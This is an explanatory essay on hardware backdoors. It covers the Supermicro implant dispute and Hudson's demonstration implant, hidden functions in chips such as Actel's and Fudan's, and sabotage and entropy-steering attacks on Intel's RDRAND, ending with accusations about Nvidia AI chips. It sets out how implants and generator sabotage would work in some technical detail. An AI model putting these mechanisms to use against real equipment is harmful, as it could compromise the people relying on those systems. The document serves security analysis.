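Bloomberg illustrated its article with an animation that highlighted one spot on a Supermicro board. Theo Markettos, a hardware researcher at Cambridge, identified the board in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*. The spot was an empty space for an alternative memory chip, between the BMC and the memory chip that the board used. He thought this was just the right place for an implant, though he allowed that an artist might have chosen it. He also downloaded the BMC's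 firmware and saw no sign that the BMC would check a signature before running it. An implant could change a few settings so that the BMC fetched its software over the network from an attacker's computer, so it would not need to hold a whole spying program.

Hudson built a more limited implant and showed that it was still enough. It replaced a single resistor on the wire that carries data from the memory chip to the BMC.

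1. A resistor has only two connections, so the implant had no power supply, no timing signal and no way to see which data the BMC had requested. It drew its power from the data signal itself.
2. It worked out the timing from the shortest pulses, and recognised its place in the data from the fixed patterns that mark the start of files.
3. It could not send bits of its own. It could only interrupt the wire, which turned a 1 into a 0.
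4. Empty memory of this type consists entirely of ones. The area that held the BMC's settings was about three megabytes and mostly empty, so the implant could write there by switching off selected bits.
5. It wrote a short script in place of one that configures the network. The BMC ran the script with full privileges as it started.

The third step limits the implant only where data already exists. An empty byte is 11111111 and the letter A is 01000001, so the implant can write an A by switching off six bits. It could not then change the A into a C (01000011), because that would mean turning a 0 into a 1. Hudson targeted the empty space because most of the BMC's program was compressed and could not usefully be altered this way.

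On real hardware the implant worked about one time in eight. When it failed, it rarely caused a crash, which Hudson considered an advantage for a spy because the owner would find it harder to tell which machines had an implant. For the live demonstration he used an emulated BMC, on which it worked about two times in three. The implant leaves the memory chip's contents unchanged, so reading the chip would not reveal it and rewriting the chip would not remove it. To detect it, an engineer would have to measure the signal right at the BMC's contacts.

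Hudson's prototype was slightly larger than a resistor and relied on external circuitry, though he argued that a chip factory could fit everything into the space. A year later Monta Elkins, of the security company FoxGuard, put an implant in a Cisco firewall using a chip from a $2 circuit board, a $150 soldering tool and a $40 microscope, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*. Neither man claimed that such attacks were common. In Boing Boing's *Proof-of-concept supply-chain poisoning* (2019), Elkins says he wants people to know that such implants "are not imaginary".

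### Why a working demonstration settled so little

Hudson ended his talk by asking whether the attack had happened, and answered, "I don't know." A later paper, *PA-Boot* (2022), calls an implant of this kind a proof of concept for Bloomberg's "Big Hack". Neither demonstration confirms Bloomberg's report, because the researchers made the implants themselves. Their work does show that such an attack is technically possible, which Supermicro came close to denying when it argued that an outsider would not know enough about its boards. But a false report that a competent engineer helped to shape would also describe a workable attack, so the demonstrations don't help distinguish it from a true one.

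Some of the technical detail in Bloomberg's first article may have come from an engineer's hypothetical example. Joe FitzPatrick, who trains people in hardware security and was one of only two sources the article named, had explained to the reporters how such an implant might work. He later told the podcast *Risky Business* that he found it strange that their anonymous sources then confirmed everything he had described. He had also sent one reporter a catalogue link to show what a signal coupler looked like, and the part in Bloomberg's picture resembled it. If the account that Bloomberg published came from FitzPatrick's example, its technical plausibility is not independent evidence that it is true.

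FitzPatrick wrote on the website of his training business, Securing Hardware, that he was "confident there's some truth to the story" but suspected that details had got lost between the sources and the published story. A coupler of that kind is a mobile phone part and would attract attention on a server board. He also published a message from September 2017 in which he had ranked ways of attacking a server's hardware. His first two choices were to change the contents of existing memory chips, and his third was to solder on a device to intercept the data.

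Other specialists made the same objection about easier methods. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the attack plausible but thought there were easier, more effective and less obvious ways to put a backdoor in such equipment. Hudson found one by accident on another manufacturer's server, where he could connect to the BMC's diagnostic port, press enter and get full control without a password. The best answer to this objection is that owners often install new firmware before they use a server, which would erase malicious firmware from the factory but leave an implant in place. A spy service would value that, though perhaps not enough to risk leaving thousands of implants in the victims' hands.

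The spies would also have had to get data out. One reader of Markettos's article, who managed computing clusters, pointed out that a sensible operator keeps BMCs on a network with no route to the internet. A BMC can sometimes reach the internet through the server's main network connection instead, but that traffic passes through the part of the network that companies like Amazon watch most closely. As FitzPatrick put it, if millions of altered boards contacted the same server, everyone would notice.

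ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories* remarks that none of the 17 sources seems to have taken a photograph, although the boards had supposedly also been in places where cameras were allowed. Weaver, who found Bloomberg's article plausible, wrote on the day it came out that he expected independent confirmation within a few weeks, because only one company had to find one altered server and hand it to a security firm "hungry for press". His reasoning was good, and it counts against the story now that years have passed without such a discovery.

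### A test for hardware allegations

The dispute suggests five things to look for in any claim of this kind.

1. **A specimen.** Outsiders can examine the altered device, or at least a detailed record of it.
2. **Independent replication.** Somebody with no stake in the claim has found the same thing.
3. **A mechanism.** The device could do what the accusers describe, and this would get past a protection that the product was supposed to have.
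4. **A motive that beats cheaper routes.** A capable attacker would have had some reason to prefer this method.
5. **Costly denials.** The people who deny the claim would suffer if it turned out to be true.

The first two can establish that a hidden function exists. The others only make a claim more or less likely, and the fifth counts against the accusers.

Bloomberg's report describes a plausible mechanism and partly explains the motive, but it has no specimen, and the two known searches for one found nothing. The denials are the hardest part to explain away. Apple and Amazon were the alleged victims, so they could have declined to comment. As listed companies, they would face shareholder lawsuits and regulatory penalties if they had lied. A secret order might explain silence, but Apple denied being under one.

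As a rough calculation, suppose 30 companies had altered boards, and each had only a one-in-ten chance of finding a chip and letting the public learn of it. The chance of the long silence would then be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. It would be higher if the government had persuaded all of them to keep quiet, because their decisions would no longer be independent. But then the official statements and the companies' denials would have to be part of the same deception.

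The story is therefore probably wrong as Bloomberg told it. Something smaller may lie behind it, such as tampered firmware or a few altered machines, and the 2021 article moved closer to that version.

A true accusation can also fail the test. In 1995 Crypto AG's critics had witnesses and a set of minutes, but no published analysis of a rigged machine, and the company denied everything. Its denials carried little risk for its real owner, the CIA, because the agency did not answer to shareholders or a stock exchange. Anonymous sources can also be right. Jordan Robertson, one of the two reporters on the Supermicro articles, later wrote Bloomberg's account of the break-in at Juniper. In that case, researchers already had the altered software, so readers had to rely on his sources only for who was responsible and why.

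### Hidden functions that were not always backdoors

With most real discoveries, by contrast, researchers can show that an undocumented function exists, and the argument is about whether to call it a backdoor.

| Product | Can outsiders examine it? | Does it get past a protection? | How well the word "backdoor" fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro boards (2018) | No | It would, if it existed | Unproved |
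| Actel ProASIC3 (2012) | Yes | Yes, with a hidden key and access to the test port | Fits the function, but there is no evidence of espionage |
| Fudan card chips (2024) | Yes | Yes, with one key for every card of the model | Fits |
| ESP32 (2025) | Yes | Not by itself | Does not fit |
| Chinese solar inverters (2025) | No | Unknown | Unproved |

The ProASIC3 is a chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. Actel, the American company that designed it, promoted it as highly secure, and military customers used it. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported finding undocumented commands on the port used for testing the chip. A secret key protected the commands, and the researchers extracted it by measuring faint signals the chip gave off as it worked. With the key, someone connected to the port could read out the customer's design,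 change the security keys or permanently damage the chip. Nobody could remove the commands from chips already sold.

Some early headlines blamed China, but the paper offered no evidence for this. The security researcher Robert Graham argued that the function was much more likely to be a leftover debugging feature. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, said it was an internal test facility that was disabled in all shipped devices. The company added that nobody could enter it on a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode, but Skorobogatov and Woods had reported extracting passcodes too, which weakened that assurance. Microsemi also said, more convincingly, that customers could choose a stricter setting that blocked passcodes altogether.

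The function was probably meant for testing, as Graham thought. But the company knew it was in the chips it sold, so it differs from a password that a developer forgot to remove. It was deliberate, undisclosed to customers and locked with a secret, and it bypassed the chip's advertised protection. It is reasonable to call it a backdoor, but attributing it to China was a mistake.

The label was even better justified for the FM11RF08S, a contactless card chip from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics. Hotels and offices use such cards as door keys. In August 2024 Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab sent the chip undocumented commands and found one that accepted a key shared by every card of the model. Anyone with that key and a few minutes' access to a card could recover all the keys its owner had set, and then copy the card. Teuwen published his method, so anyone with a suitable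 reader and a cheap card could check it.

This is close to a textbook backdoor, but its purpose is still unclear. Teuwen found a similar function, with a different key, in Fudan's previous model, and that second key also worked on some old cards from the Dutch company NXP and the German company Infineon. A shared test feature or a copied design would explain this more easily than a Chinese intelligence operation. The function also gave less new power than it seems to, because these cards imitate the MIFARE Classic, an older product whose cipher researchers had broken by 2008. But the new chip was supposed to resist the known attacks, so the hidden key mattered to buyers who relied on that resistance.

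The ESP32 shows how the word "backdoor" can be misapplied. It is a cheap Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chip made by the Shanghai company Espressif. By 2023, Espressif had sold more than a billion wireless chips. In March 2025 the Spanish security company Tarlogic announced it had found a "backdoor" in the ESP32, consisting of 29 undocumented commands that could read and write the chip's memory, change its Bluetooth address and send unusual Bluetooth packets. Espressif confirmed that the commands existed.

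The commands go to the chip's Bluetooth controller from the program that runs the device, not over the air. An attacker who can send them normally controls that program already, and so has most of the access that the commands give. Espressif called them debugging commands, said they could not be triggered by radio or over the internet, and promised an update to remove access. Other specialists pointed out that Bluetooth chips from Western companies have similar commands. Within days Tarlogic changed its description to "hidden feature". The commands do not let an attacker break into a device, but they might help one who has already broken in to stay there, which is a reason to document them.

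In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart electricity grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use on the grid. They had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, did not name the manufacturers, and could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear on the country's achievements, but it would have lost nothing by denying the report even if it were true.

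The motive here is easier to believe than in the Supermicro case. Utilities install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating with China, and a separate cellular radio would bypass them. A hostile state that could switch off many inverters at once might cause a blackout. But manufacturers often already have a remote connection for maintenance. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently during a commercial dispute between two suppliers. In August 2025 the US Federal Highway Administration warned state agencies about undocumented radios in foreign-made inverters and batteries, so at least one public authority took the finding seriously, though it did not publish a specimen either.

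A teardown with photographs and a model number would establish whether the radios exist. Deciding whether they are backdoors would take more evidence, because a manufacturer may fit a standard communications board for remote monitoring and not document it. The US Department of Energy told Reuters that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know what their equipment could do. An investigator would have to find out whether the radios were active, whom they contacted and whether they could change how the inverters ran.

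## Intel's RDRAND and the distrust of random numbers made inside a chip

RDRAND is an instruction that gives a program random numbers made inside the processor. Intel introduced it in 2012 with its Ivy Bridge processors. Unlike the ESP32's hidden commands, RDRAND is fully documented, but a buyer cannot check that its numbers are as unpredictable as Intel promises. A backdoor is possible, but no public evidence shows that anyone put one in. After the NSA disclosures of September 2013, the developers of Linux and FreeBSD, two free operating systems, had to decide how far to trust RDRAND. Most of their solutions mix it with other sources of randomness, which an enclave usually lacks.

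### From electrical noise to a random number

Intel hired a company called Cryptography Research to review the generator. *Analysis of Intel's Ivy Bridge Digital Random Number Generator* (Hamburg, Kocher and Marson, 2012) describes a design that relies heavily on AES, the cipher that won NIST's open competition. AES uses a key to turn each 128-bit block into another block that looks random.

1. A small circuit balances between two states until heat noise tips it into one or the other, which gives a 0 or a 1. This happens about three billion times a second.
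2. The generator collects the bits into blocks of 256 and counts how often six short patterns occur. There should be between 110 and 164 ones, for example. These checks catch a circuit that is stuck or repeating itself.
3. A conditioning step compresses the blocks with AES, using a fixed key that is the same in every chip. This removes most of the unevenness in the raw bits.
4. The conditioned bits refresh a secret key *K* and a counter *V*. The generator adds 1 to *V*, encrypts it under *K* and outputs the result, AES*ₖ*(*V*). It refreshes both values after every output if demand is light, and after 512 outputs at the latest.
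5. RDRAND hands the program 64 bits of output and sets a flag to 1. If the generator has detected a failure, the program gets a zero and the flag is 0.

A related instruction, RDSEED, supplies conditioned bits from the third step. Intel provides it for software that needs a starting value for its own generator.

On a typical chip, the shares of ones and zeros in the raw bits differed by about 12 percentage points, and on the worst chip by almost 25. The design allows for this bias with a large margin. At startup it gathers more than 33,000 raw bits to make one 128-bit key, which would be sound even if each raw bit contained only 0.004 bits of entropy. Hamburg and colleagues considered the output good enough to use directly for keys, but still thought it most prudent to combine it with any other available source of randomness.

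The reviewers had Intel's documentation and access to the main developers, but no Ivy Bridge processors. Intel sent them measurements from pre-production chips. Their report is therefore good evidence that the design is sound, but much weaker evidence that every chip sold follows it.

### Why the output cannot clear the generator

Hamburg and colleagues also noted that no practical test of a generator's output can confirm that it is random. Suppose the designer sabotages the chip by replacing the changing key *K* with a fixed key *k*, keeping a copy, and starting the counter at 0. The chip then puts out AES*ₖ*(0), AES*ₖ*(1), AES*ₖ*(2) and so on. This sequence has no entropy, but anyone who could tell it from random numbers without knowing *k* would have found a serious flaw in AES.

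The designer needs only one complete 128-bit output to predict the next. Decrypting it with *k* reveals the counter, and the designer can then add 1 and encrypt again. The honest generator also encrypts a counter with AES, but its key comes from a different source, and this difference can't be seen in the output.

This backdoor would be harder to keep exclusive than the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the secret key *k* would be inside the product. A rival who extracted *k* from one chip could predict the random numbers from every chip with the same key.

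With access to the raw noise, a tester could check the circuit's output before AES hides any faults in it. Intel allowed this on test chips but disabled it on the ones it sold. It argued that test connections could undermine the generator's security, which is a reasonable concern because an attacker might use them to read or influence the numbers. Metzger (2013) argued in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that chip companies should provide the raw output anyway. He was less worried about the engineers than about having to trust "every single individual in a long supply chain". Even raw output would be only partly reassuring, because a saboteur could alter a later stage instead.

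### A Trojan made by changing the doping

Metzger was reacting to *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which describes how a chip factory could weaken a random number generator derived from Intel's design without adding any transistors or wires.

Manufacturers dope silicon, adding small amounts of other elements to control how it conducts electricity. One kind of doping leaves the silicon with extra electrons, and the other with too few. If a factory swaps the two kinds in the right parts of a transistor, it can connect the output permanently to the power supply or cut it off, while the wiring still looks normal.

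The researchers applied this to the flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit of *K* or *V*. They fixed all 128 bits of *K* and all but *n* bits of *V* at values the saboteur knows. Each number from the generator then has only 2*ⁿ* possible values instead of 2¹²⁸. With *n* = 32, that is about 4.3 billion, few enough for an ordinary computer to search. This requires changing only four of the 32 transistors in each of 224 flip-flops.

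The sabotaged generator can still pass its self-test. Whenever the chip starts, it temporarily replaces the noise with a known sequence, runs the generator, and compares a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. The sabotage changes the output, but the saboteur can choose the fixed bits freely, and a few billion simulated attempts are enough to find a choice that gives the right checksum. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so it appears to work normally. A much longer checksum would have made this search impractical, although a saboteur could also tamper with the self-test itself.

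With *n* = 32 the output also passed NIST's standard set of statistical tests, but a simpler check for repeated outputs would have caught it. With only 4.3 billion possible outputs, the same 128-bit number will probably turn up twice among the first 77,000 or so, which is little more than a megabyte of data. A sound generator would practically never repeat one. The saboteur can avoid this by choosing a larger *n*, but the search then takes longer. At *n* = 64 a repeat becomes likely only after about five billion outputs.

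Becker and colleagues did not manufacture a sabotaged processor, and they knew of no hardware Trojan found in practice. They believed that inspectors would struggle to see a change in doping, because the usual method is to photograph a chip's layers and compare the wiring with the plans. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara of Mitsubishi Electric and colleagues showed that such a change can be seen. They stripped chips down to the metal contacts that touch the silicon and scanned them with electron and ion beams. Contacts above the two kinds of doping differed in brightness. The method destroys the chip, and the inspector still needs to know what the correct doping is. Imaging a whole modern processor this way is also a much larger job than checking a few test circuits.

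### The 2013 petition and FreeBSD's decision

Intel had encouraged programmers to rely on RDRAND directly. *Trojan hardware RDRAND*, a message in an online discussion group, quotes David Johnston, one of RDRAND's designers, advising them to use it "wherever you need a random number". According to the same message, Linux seems for a time to have let RDRAND override its other sources of randomness. Linux Pro Magazine's *Linus Says No Backdoor in Linux* reports that Theodore Ts'o, who maintained the Linux random number generator, said in September 2013 that he was glad he had resisted pressure from Intel to use RDRAND alone.

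The leaked NSA papers had given people a specific reason to worry about chips. One of the SIGINT Enabling Project's aims for 2013 was to complete the "enabling" of encryption chips used in VPN and web encryption devices. The newspapers removed the maker's name, and the passage doesn't mention random numbers in general-purpose processors.

That month a British programmer, Kyle Condon, started a petition asking the Linux developers to remove RDRAND from the system's random number generator. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, told the petitioners in *Decision Maker Response* (Torvalds, 2013) to read the code, learn about cryptography and admit they were wrong. "We actually know what we are doing. You don't," he wrote. He argued that because Linux used RDRAND as one of many inputs, even a backdoored RDRAND could only improve the result.

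FreeBSD, by contrast, used a machine's hardware generator, if it had one, instead of its software generator, Yarrow, as O'Brien (2013), *random(4) plugin infrastructure for mulitple RNG in a modular fashion*, explained that August. At a meeting in Malta in September, the developers decided to feed the output of RDRAND and of Padlock, a similar generator from the chip company VIA, into Yarrow along with its other inputs. "We cannot trust them any more," they wrote in FreeBSD's *EuroBSDcon 2013 Developer Summit Special Status Report* (2013). Programs could still call the hardware directly.

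FreeBSD kept using the chips but stopped relying on them alone. Torvalds said Linux already worked this way. Some headlines made the change sound more drastic, including Help Net Security's *FreeBSD ditches suspect hardware-based crypto*. That article connects the decision to the revelations about the NSA and NIST, but the developers had no evidence against either product.

### Mixing, and a processor that reads the other inputs

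Torvalds's argument relies on a property of independent bits. Suppose a computer adds a bit from a fair coin to a bit supplied by an enemy, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The enemy's bit either leaves the coin's bit unchanged or flips it, so the result is as unpredictable as the coin unless the enemy knows how the coin landed. A computer can therefore combine RDRAND with the timing of key presses, disk activity and network traffic, and the result will be unpredictable as long as one of these sources is good.

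A processor handles all the sources of randomness that an operating system mixes together, so a malicious one could use RDRAND to cancel out the others. In 2013 Linux mixed its other sources into a pool, calculated a hash of the pool, and then combined the hash with RDRAND's output using XOR, which gives 0 wherever two bits match. If the hash was 1011 and a malicious RDRAND could read it, RDRAND could supply 1011 too and make the result 0000. It could also produce any other sequence that its designer could predict. Hornby's *Prototyping an RDRAND Backdoor in Bochs* demonstrated this on a simulated processor, but did not claim that Intel's chips behaved that way.

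Torvalds's argument therefore held for a bad generator, but not for a processor that also monitored the other inputs. In a small repair, Ts'o (2013), in *[PATCH] random*, moved RDRAND's contribution from the end of the calculation to the start of the hash, where a processor could no longer use it to cancel the other inputs by simple addition. He clearly thought the danger was remote, and presented the change as a way to calm people who believed the NSA could hide such a backdoor from hundreds of Intel engineers.

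Hashing still leaves some room for an attack. Daniel Bernstein, the cryptographer who had criticised Dual_EC_DRBG, described one on the cr.yp.to blog (2014). In his example, the system hashes two honest inputs, *x* and *y*, together with a third from a malicious processor that can read both.

1. The processor picks a random number *r* and calculates the hash of *x*, *y* and *r*.
2. If the hash does not begin with 0000, the processor picks another *r*.
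3. After 16 attempts on average it finds one that works, and supplies it as its random number.

People would soon notice if the results kept beginning with 0000. The processor is therefore designed to make them begin with successive four-bit pieces of AES*ₖ*(0), AES*ₖ*(1) and so on, a pattern that only somebody who knows *k* can see.

Controlling four bits of a long key does little harm, but the Digital Signature Algorithm is more fragile. An attacker who knows the first four bits of each signature's random number can work out the permanent private key after a fairly small number of signatures. The processor could also use the bits it controls to leak an encrypted copy of another key, a few bits at a time.

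In *Entropy Attacks!*, a cryptography mailing list discussion of Bernstein's post, Ts'o (2014) objected that each extra bit of control doubles the work, so cutting a 256-bit key to 128 bits would take the processor 2¹²⁸ attempts. This is correct, but Bernstein had already said that keys were not the main danger. Ts'o was willing to believe that Intel's random number generator might be malicious, because it is a separate component that few people work on. His second and better objection was that making the rest of the processor spy on memory would require keeping at least 10 to 100 times as many engineers quiet, and that the NSA could get more for its effort by corrupting a company that issues website certificates.

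The Crypto AG case partly supports him. The company's engineers noticed that something was wrong, and one went to the police, but the operation continued for another four decades.

Bernstein proposed collecting entropy once, making a single 256-bit key, and calculating every later "random" number from it. A malicious source would then have only one chance to interfere. He also suggested reading the most suspect source first, before the others have produced any output it could read. Kelsey (2014), in *Entropy Attacks!*, made the same suggestion for RDRAND, though he thought it was probably "pointless paranoia", since a machine with a malicious processor can hardly be secure anyway.

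The most serious objection to the whole debate is Kelsey's last point, that a processor that can read memory and choose its output accordingly could simply copy the keys. The best answer is that a copied key has to leave the machine somehow, and unusual traffic may reveal the theft. Predictable random numbers, by contrast, go out with ordinary encrypted connections, so an eavesdropper can exploit them without contacting the machine.

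### A setting for trusting the processor

Mixing takes time because a computer that has just started has had few key presses or disk operations to measure. Linux counts the entropy it has collected and can make programs wait until there is enough. RDRAND could end the wait immediately, but only if Linux treated its output as unpredictable.

As one compromise, the Intel engineer H. Peter Anvin proposed counting RDSEED's bits at half their nominal entropy, an idea that came from Torvalds (hpa, 2014). This would allow for a mediocre generator, but if there were a backdoor, its owner could predict all of the bits, and even half credit would be too much.

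Ts'o (2018), in a second message titled *[PATCH] random*, proposed letting whoever builds the system decide whether to trust the processor's maker, through a setting that would be off by default. Linux would mix in RDRAND either way, and the setting determined only whether that was enough to start the random number generator. Ts'o later pointed out that a generator that began in a predictable state could stay predictable after startup.

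His reasons were largely political. He imagined a Chinese company making its own processors after American sanctions. He did not want Linux developers to trust Intel automatically and then have to explain why they would not also trust "a company owned and controlled by a PLA general" (a general in the Chinese army). No technical test could have justified trusting one company over the other, because outsiders can't audit either company's generator from its output.

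Jason Donenfeld's *random*, the note to a 2022 change that made Linux trust RDRAND by default, reports that every major Linux distribution had already enabled that setting. His reasons for the change include a faster start and the many other sources of randomness that Linux soon mixes in. He also argues that a processor can no longer steer the result, because every use of RDRAND now goes through a hash and steering it would mean running the hash backwards. Hashing rules out the cancelling attack on the 2013 code, but not Bernstein's attack, which only tries one input after another until a few bits of the result come out right.

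Donenfeld conceded that RDRAND could still contain a backdoor with a fixed key, like the encrypted counter, but he found it hard to imagine why anyone who feared this would use the processor at all. In November, Donenfeld (2022) removed the setting from the build options because hardly anyone left it off, but he kept a switch that owners can set at startup.

### Faults that nobody planted

All of the publicly confirmed failures of these generators look accidental. Bernstein and Lange (2014) warned in *Randomness generation* that a program using only RDRAND has no good way to handle a failure. If the program keeps requesting a number, it may hang. If it ignores the warning flag, it uses bad data. If it stops, it can't encrypt anything.

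The problem was worse on several AMD processors, whose own version of RDRAND failed without warning. On some older models, it returned only ones after the computer woke from sleep, while the flag still indicated success. In 2019 Linux began hiding the instruction on those models. That summer, the new Ryzen 3000 processors had a similar fault from the moment they were switched on, which prevented some versions of Linux from starting. AMD distributed a fix through motherboard makers. A system that mixed RDRAND with other sources could still make good keys on these machines.

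In June 2020, researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and ETH Zurich published CrossTalk, which showed that a program on one core of an Intel processor could read what RDRAND had just delivered to another. The cores share one generator and a small temporary store through which its output passes. The researchers used the leak to recover a signing key from an enclave after it had made a single signature. Statistical tests would not have revealed the flaw, because the numbers were random. Intel's repair made RDRAND much slower.

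In February 2025 Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode updates. AMD signs a hash of each update, but the hash depended on a key that AMD had copied from an example in a NIST publication. Anyone with full control of the machine could therefore write an update that the processor accepted as genuine. To demonstrate this, Google released an update that made RDRAND return the number 4 every time. Google deliberately made the instruction also report failure, so that nobody could use the update against properly written programs, but a real attacker would have left that out.

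The demonstration shows that microcode can control RDRAND on a processor that left the factory in good order, which had previously been only a theoretical possibility. AMD could do the same without exploiting a flaw, because it holds the signing key. The demonstration also undermines Trask and colleagues' assumption about enclaves that a data centre's operator cannot alter the vendor's low-level code to target one victim. On an AMD server without the fix, the operator could. The attestation report shows whether a server has AMD's fix, so an outsider can refuse to use one that lacks it.

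Later in 2025 an engineer at Meta reported that RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 processors returned zero far too often while signalling success. AMD confirmed the fault in the 16-bit and 32-bit versions of the instruction, said the 64-bit version was unaffected, and issued new microcode. Excess zeros are easy to spot once somebody looks for them. A saboteur would have avoided such a visible flaw, so the discovery of these faults is weak evidence that testers would find a backdoor.

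### Machines that have no other source

A confidential virtual machine is a complete virtual computer inside an enclave, usually on somebody else's server. Its user assumes that the host, the software running the server, may be hostile. Mixing RDRAND's output with other sources is much less useful here, because the host supplies the virtual disk, the network traffic and most of the timing signals, and can therefore observe or choose nearly everything that an ordinary Linux system would collect as entropy.

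Kirill Shutemov, an Intel developer, raised the problem in January 2024 in *[RFC] Randomness on confidential computing platforms*. His colleague Hansen (2024) described one scenario, in which the host uses up the processor's supply of random numbers so that RDRAND fails inside the virtual machine. A program that didn't check the flag reporting the failure could then make a key from the zeros RDRAND returned.

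Donenfeld (2024), in *x86/coco*, concluded that RDRAND was "the only remaining source of entropy" for confidential virtual machines. His change makes Linux request 256 bits from RDRAND as such a machine starts, and halt if it cannot get them. On an ordinary computer, Linux would continue and gather entropy elsewhere. The change went into Linux 6.9 that April, according to Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken*.

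Halting is the right response when the generator reports a failure, but Linux cannot detect a generator that encrypts a counter under a secret key and reports success. The user of a confidential virtual machine therefore depends on the processor's maker both to certify the enclave's identity and to supply the random numbers used to generate its keys. Attestation doesn't remove the second dependence, because a valid report can show which microcode the processor is running but not whether its random numbers are predictable.

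Once the enclave has proved its identity, the user could send it extra random numbers. But they would have to travel over an encrypted connection, and the enclave would have used RDRAND to make its secret for that connection. Anyone who could predict RDRAND's output and record the traffic could also read the extra numbers.

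## Accusations of backdoors and tracking in AI chips

Buyers of Nvidia's AI chips face much the same problem as buyers of Intel's processors, because the chips run closed firmware that only the vendor can fully explain. In July 2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one. At the time, members of the US Congress were trying to require exported chips to report their location. By the end of 2026 Nvidia had decided to require some foreign customers to run software that reports the chips' location.

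### Four functions that people confuse

People often use the word "backdoor" for four different things. Telemetry is data about how a chip is running, such as its temperature, power use and workload. Location verification lets someone other than the chip's holder check roughly where it is. A kill switch lets an outsider disable the chip. The fourth, secretly copying the holder's data, is more serious than the other three.

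| Function | Who could use it | Would the holder know? | Evidence for Nvidia's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting telemetry | The operator, and Nvidia if it hosts the data | Yes, if the operator installs the software | Nvidia offers it openly |
| Verifying location | The operator, Nvidia and government auditors | Yes, if the check is declared | Nvidia offers it openly |
| Disabling the chip | Whoever controls the switch, or can give orders to those who do | Perhaps not until somebody used it | Alleged by China, denied by Nvidia |
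| Secretly reading data | Whoever holds the secret | No | Alleged by China, denied by Nvidia |

Telemetry can also be sensitive, because a rival with months of power and workload readings might work out when a company trained a large model and how many chips it used.

A common proposal for verifying location is to time how quickly the chip replies to a message.

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
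2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.
4. Since signals have a maximum speed, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. The chip's holder can delay a reply but can't speed it up. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only be due to a bad connection. The method depends on the chip's key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shanghai.

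### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to meet American export limits. The US government blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and to submit supporting documents. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. It also cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator did not name a suspect component or publish a test.

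Nvidia replied within days that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. The company argued that hackers could also use a backdoor, and that a kill switch in hardware would be a flaw the owner could never remove. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

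Nvidia also cited the failure of the Clipper chip, which it said had allowed "malicious parties to tamper with the software". The Juniper break-in would have supported Nvidia's argument better, because Clipper's known flaw did not help outsiders.

The accusation is weak by the test that the Supermicro dispute suggested. There is no specimen, no independent replication and no description of a mechanism. American officials had little motive to hide a location check in a chip they were allowing into China, though they might have wanted a way to switch the chip off or read its data. Nvidia took a risk by denying the accusation, because a proven lie could have ended its business in China and led to lawsuits from investors. The Chinese government had another reason to raise doubts about the H20, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and that August it discouraged them from ordering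 Nvidia's. The backdoor is therefore only alleged, and on weaker evidence than Bloomberg offered against Supermicro.

China does have a good argument for caution that doesn't depend on finding a backdoored chip. Nvidia has to obey American law, and it controls both the closed firmware and the keys that sign updates to it. The leaked NSA papers listed the "enabling" of commercial encryption chips as a goal, and American lawmakers were openly asking for controls inside AI chips. A buyer can't prove that a chip has no hidden functions, so it can reasonably demand assurances from the seller or buy elsewhere. But the same argument applies to almost any complex chip from a rival country, so it can't establish whether this one has a backdoor.

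### Hidden trackers and the Chip Security Act

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Its unnamed sources described trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, sometimes in the packaging and sometimes inside the machines. The report remains an allegation. If it is right, the method resembles the NSA's interdiction, but the aim was to follow the goods rather than read anyone's data. The reported trackers were separate devices, so finding one would not show that Nvidia had put anything in its chips.

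The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make tracking a public requirement. The original bill called for location verification in advanced chips sold abroad, but not for kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether an exported chip had been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic inspections. Rehman objects that if inspections were predictable, smugglers could move the evidence beforehand.

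Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company declarations as another option. The strictest option would require a chip to signal its location when it comes online.

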